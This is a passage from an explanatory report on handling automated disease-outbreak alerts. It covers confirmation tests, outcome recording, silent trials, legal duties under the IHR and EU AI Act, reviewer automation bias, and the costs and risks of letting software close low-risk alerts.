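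According to Wang and colleagues, China requires a phone call or visit for every alert and a report within 12 hours. From 2011 to 2013, however, staff checked 64 percent of count-based alerts only against surveillance data. If a phone call takes 15 minutes, calling about all of those alerts would have taken an average county only about 13 hours a year, though busy counties would have needed much more. Nobody appears to have tested whether the calls would have uncovered outbreaks that staff missed.

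### A second source before costly action

A second source is useful because it changes the estimated chance that an alert is real. An alert from the invented agency's stricter threshold has a 3.2 percent chance of being real. Staff could follow it up with an unrelated laboratory test that is positive in 90 percent of real outbreaks and 5 percent of false alarms. A positive result would raise the chance to 37 percent, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.3 percent.

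The second source has to be able to give a different result when the first is wrong. The New Hampshire hospital's repeated whooping cough tests could not do this because they all had the same fault. If both tests react to the same harmless bacteria, a second positive adds almost no information, and the chance stays near 3.2 percent.

Waiting for confirmation can also do harm, so a rule should cover what staff do in the meantime. They could isolate the first patients, warn nearby hospitals and prepare supplies, but wait for the second result before closing a school or giving antibiotics to a whole city. The evidence for this approach is probability theory and a few well-documented mistakes. No trial seems to have compared agencies with and without such a rule.

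### Recording outcomes and resetting thresholds

An agency needs to know what its alerts turned out to be before it can judge its detector. A simple form could record each alert as a real outbreak, a real increase that needed no action, a data error, an unexplained rise or an alert that nobody checked. The last option is essential because a blank entry, like most of those Lake and colleagues had to interpret, does not show whether anyone considered the alert.

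Even a short form is a burden when there are many alerts. At 30 seconds each, recording outcomes for the 35,000 weekly alerts in the American national system would occupy about seven full-time staff. Hurried staff may also fill in the form carelessly, as the contradictory entries in the Ontario trial suggest. An agency with too many alerts would learn more by following up a random sample properly than by collecting a hasty answer for every alert.

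Agencies can then use outcomes to help choose the threshold for each disease. Wang and colleagues report that China's national disease control centre has encouraged local agencies to study their own thresholds. The chosen percentile changes only when someone resets it.

After a yearly review, an agency could reasonably raise the threshold for a disease with hundreds of false alarms and no outbreaks. It is much harder to judge from one year of data whether a threshold misses too many outbreaks. In Songjiang, a single week in December determined the threshold for chickenpox. Agencies should therefore combine several years of outcomes, or add artificial outbreaks to the data, before judging sensitivity.

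A change of system or data provider can require a reset before the next yearly review. England's service has gone through 13 versions of its systems and data providers in 25 years. When one national telephone helpline replaced another, staff had to adjust the statistical baselines, even though the new service reported on much the same symptoms.

### Trying out a new detector silently

In a silent trial, a new detector runs on live data and logs its alerts, but staff don't act on them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) showed why this can be worthwhile by testing a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the score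 rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

Three months would be enough to measure the workload an outbreak detector creates, but not its benefit. With the looser threshold, the invented agency would log about 900 false alarms and detect four of about five outbreaks. Because there would be so few outbreaks, the detector's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. The agency could narrow this range by also running the detector on old data with known outbreaks.

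Someone still has to check a sample of the logged alerts for the agency to learn how many were false. A silent trial also raises an ethical problem if the log contains a real outbreak that nobody else has noticed. One solution is to keep the old detector running, as the Ontario agencies did, and let a separate reviewer report any serious threat during the trial.

Europe will soon be able to collect this kind of evidence. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) plans to roll out Epi+, a multilingual platform for event-based surveillance, in nine pilot countries in 2027. ECDC helped train 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts in Rome in November 2026, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026). If the pilot countries record how each alert ends, they could compare the platform's false alarms before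 other countries adopt it.

### What the law requires

The main international duties come from the International Health Regulations, which bind governments. National authorities must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. They must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the event may be an international public health emergency. These deadlines limit how long officials can spend on a serious report, but the regulations don't specify how to check an alert from software. If an alert sits unread for a week, a government could miss the outbreak without anyone deciding that the 48-hour assessment period had begun.

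The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not list outbreak detection among its high-risk uses. A program that counts cases by district therefore probably falls outside the strictest rules, and a simple statistical threshold may not count as AI under the Act at all. Software that makes judgements about individuals, however, can be high-risk. The list includes emergency patient triage, the sorting of emergency calls, and public authorities' assessment of the health risk an individual traveller poses. Software that helps diagnose patients may also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

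The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking. It also requires agencies to disclose when AI generated the text of an outbreak report they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

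EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This would cover an automatic quarantine order for a resident, but not normally an automatic alert about a district.

### Calls for human oversight in 2026

*The Digital Health Perspectives* (2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes prototypes that extract facts from outbreak news. It concludes that AI can speed up this work but "does not displace ultimate human responsibility", partly because language models can invent facts, their reasoning is opaque, and they adapt slowly to new knowledge. It also finds that combining several models makes the extraction more reliable. In August, the Joint Research Centre said human oversight was essential before agencies use such tools in real-world surveillance.

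Physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten made a similar argument in September, with more emphasis on fairness. They called for human oversight of major decisions, national standards and validation in local communities, according to the American Public Health Association's news release *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance* (2026). CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports that they believe public health agencies are adopting AI haphazardly and without enough vetting.

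Human oversight of "major decisions" would cover closing a school but might not cover dismissing an alert. Yet an agency can miss an outbreak by dismissing a series of alerts when no single dismissal seems major. Yang and colleagues' proposal for AI agents that check alerts has the same gap. They want human oversight to be mandatory, but people would see only the alerts that the agents passed on.

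Many of the people who would review alerts have had little training in AI. In a survey of 105 participants in field epidemiology training programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States, two-thirds used AI in their work but only one in five had been trained in it, according to CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*. Some worried about relying on AI too much, and respondents wanted practical instruction in using it for tasks such as outbreak detection.

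The survey was conducted in late 2024 and published in 2026, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Most of those who used AI used it to fix computer code, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they would judge an outbreak alert. Training bodies have begun to respond. The CDC released a teaching resource in August, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)* (2026), and ECDC's *Do's and Don'ts* limits its own trainees' use of generative AI.

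### How reliable are human reviewers?

No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias among epidemiologists reviewing outbreak alerts, and the best experiments on this bias come from medicine. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes*, which Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues wrote after a WHO forum in 2022, lists human–AI interaction among the difficulties the field faces.

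In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
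| **Very experienced** | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after incorrect advice from the software. They had the image in front of them, while an epidemiologist looking at a graph of hospital visits has less evidence to check the software's output against.

Automated advice can still improve decisions overall. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) gave 26 British family doctors a series of prescribing problems. The doctors answered each one before and after seeing computer advice, some of which was wrong. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 5 percent of cases, and a wrong answer to a correct one in 13 percent.

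Whether reviewers are biased toward accepting or dismissing outbreak alerts probably depends on what the software usually recommends. Staff who receive hundreds of false alarms are unlikely to accept the next alert too readily. A program that recommends "no action" for nearly every alert is a greater risk, because agreeing is quick and almost always right. An agency could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation, but this would take more time.

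Reviewers can also miss real outbreaks because outbreaks are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Triage is slower and more careful than searching pictures, so the figures may not carry over. But if reviewers at the invented agency missed 30 percent of the real outbreaks among its alerts, they would find about 11 a year, while the stricter threshold would detect 12 with a tenth as many alerts.

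Limited time makes careful review harder. If one analyst in England had to assess 100 alerts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they would have four and a half minutes for each. That may be enough time to compare graphs, but not to find out that a local clinic has changed its opening hours.

The English record provides only limited evidence that these decisions were good. Lake and colleagues found that nearly all the recorded features of an alert were related to the final decision, and concluded that the process was robust and consistent, but reviewers can be consistently wrong. The decisions also varied with the day of the week by far more than chance would explain. This could be because people use health services differently at weekends, or because staffing differs. The analyst's experience made much less difference than the day of the week.

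Lake and colleagues also found that their models had trouble distinguishing alerts that deserved notification from those that only needed monitoring. They inferred that experts draw on knowledge of wider threats that the database does not contain. This is plausible, but the models were scored against the experts' own decisions, so the test can't show where the experts were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people add information. Roughly 70 entries in the English record, about one in 1,000, came from analysts who noticed something in the data and added it by hand. An agency that used people only to approve or reject the software's alerts would lose these observations.

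### Should software close low-risk alerts?

Detectors already screen out most of the data without human review. The English system, for example, raises alerts for only about 100 of its 12,000 daily series. Letting a second program close some of those alerts would extend this practice. It might also be better than leaving alerts unread, as staff in many American departments do now.

Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025) argues for delegating routine follow-up to AI agents, which could notice that a laboratory has stopped reporting, send a reminder and even phone the laboratory while a person supervises the system. A mistaken reminder wastes a few minutes of the laboratory's time, but mistakenly closing an alert can do much more harm and may go unnoticed.

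The invented agency's looser threshold produces about 3,670 alerts a year, of which 16 are real. If software closed 80 percent of the alerts, including one for a real outbreak, staff would avoid about 2,930 checks and save roughly $49,000, at 20 minutes per check and $50 an hour. Automatic closure is therefore worthwhile only if detecting the missed outbreak would have prevented less than $49,000 worth of harm. The saving and the harm are about equal for a mild stomach illness, but the harm from a dangerous disease would be far greater. The risk of closing an alert therefore depends on the possible disease as well as on the probability that the alert is false.

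Random checks would not catch such a mistake quickly. If staff reviewed 5 percent of the closed alerts, they would read about 147 a year and find a missed outbreak only once in 20 years on average. These checks could reveal that the software had begun closing many alerts wrongly, but not that it occasionally missed a rare disease. Staff should also search the closed alerts whenever a doctor or laboratory reports an outbreak, to see whether the software had closed an early alert about it.

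The strongest objection to closing alerts automatically is that a model has no past decisions about new diseases to learn from. An agency could require a person to read every alert about undiagnosed severe illness, much as UKHSA singles out such reports. Staff would still have to review some false alarms, and the rule would not help if the first patients seemed to have ordinary influenza.

Legal responsibility would also be unclear. A new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. But someone who fell ill would have to show that a defect in the program caused the harm, which is difficult when a doctor might also have missed the outbreak. The directive might not cover a program that an agency built for its own use. Requiring a person to approve every closure would make it easier to assign responsibility, but it would be unfair to blame an analyst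 who had only seconds to approve each one.

Small communities could bear most of the errors even if the overall error rate were low. Suppose a program handles alerts for 100 outbreaks, 90 in cities and ten in small counties, and wrongly closes two of the city alerts and three of the county alerts. Its overall error rate is 5 percent, but it has missed 30 percent of the outbreaks in small counties. Adirim and Molten's call for local validation would address this if agencies reported errors separately by community size. Because any one county has so few outbreaks, agencies would have to pool results from many similar places before trusting the program to close alerts there.
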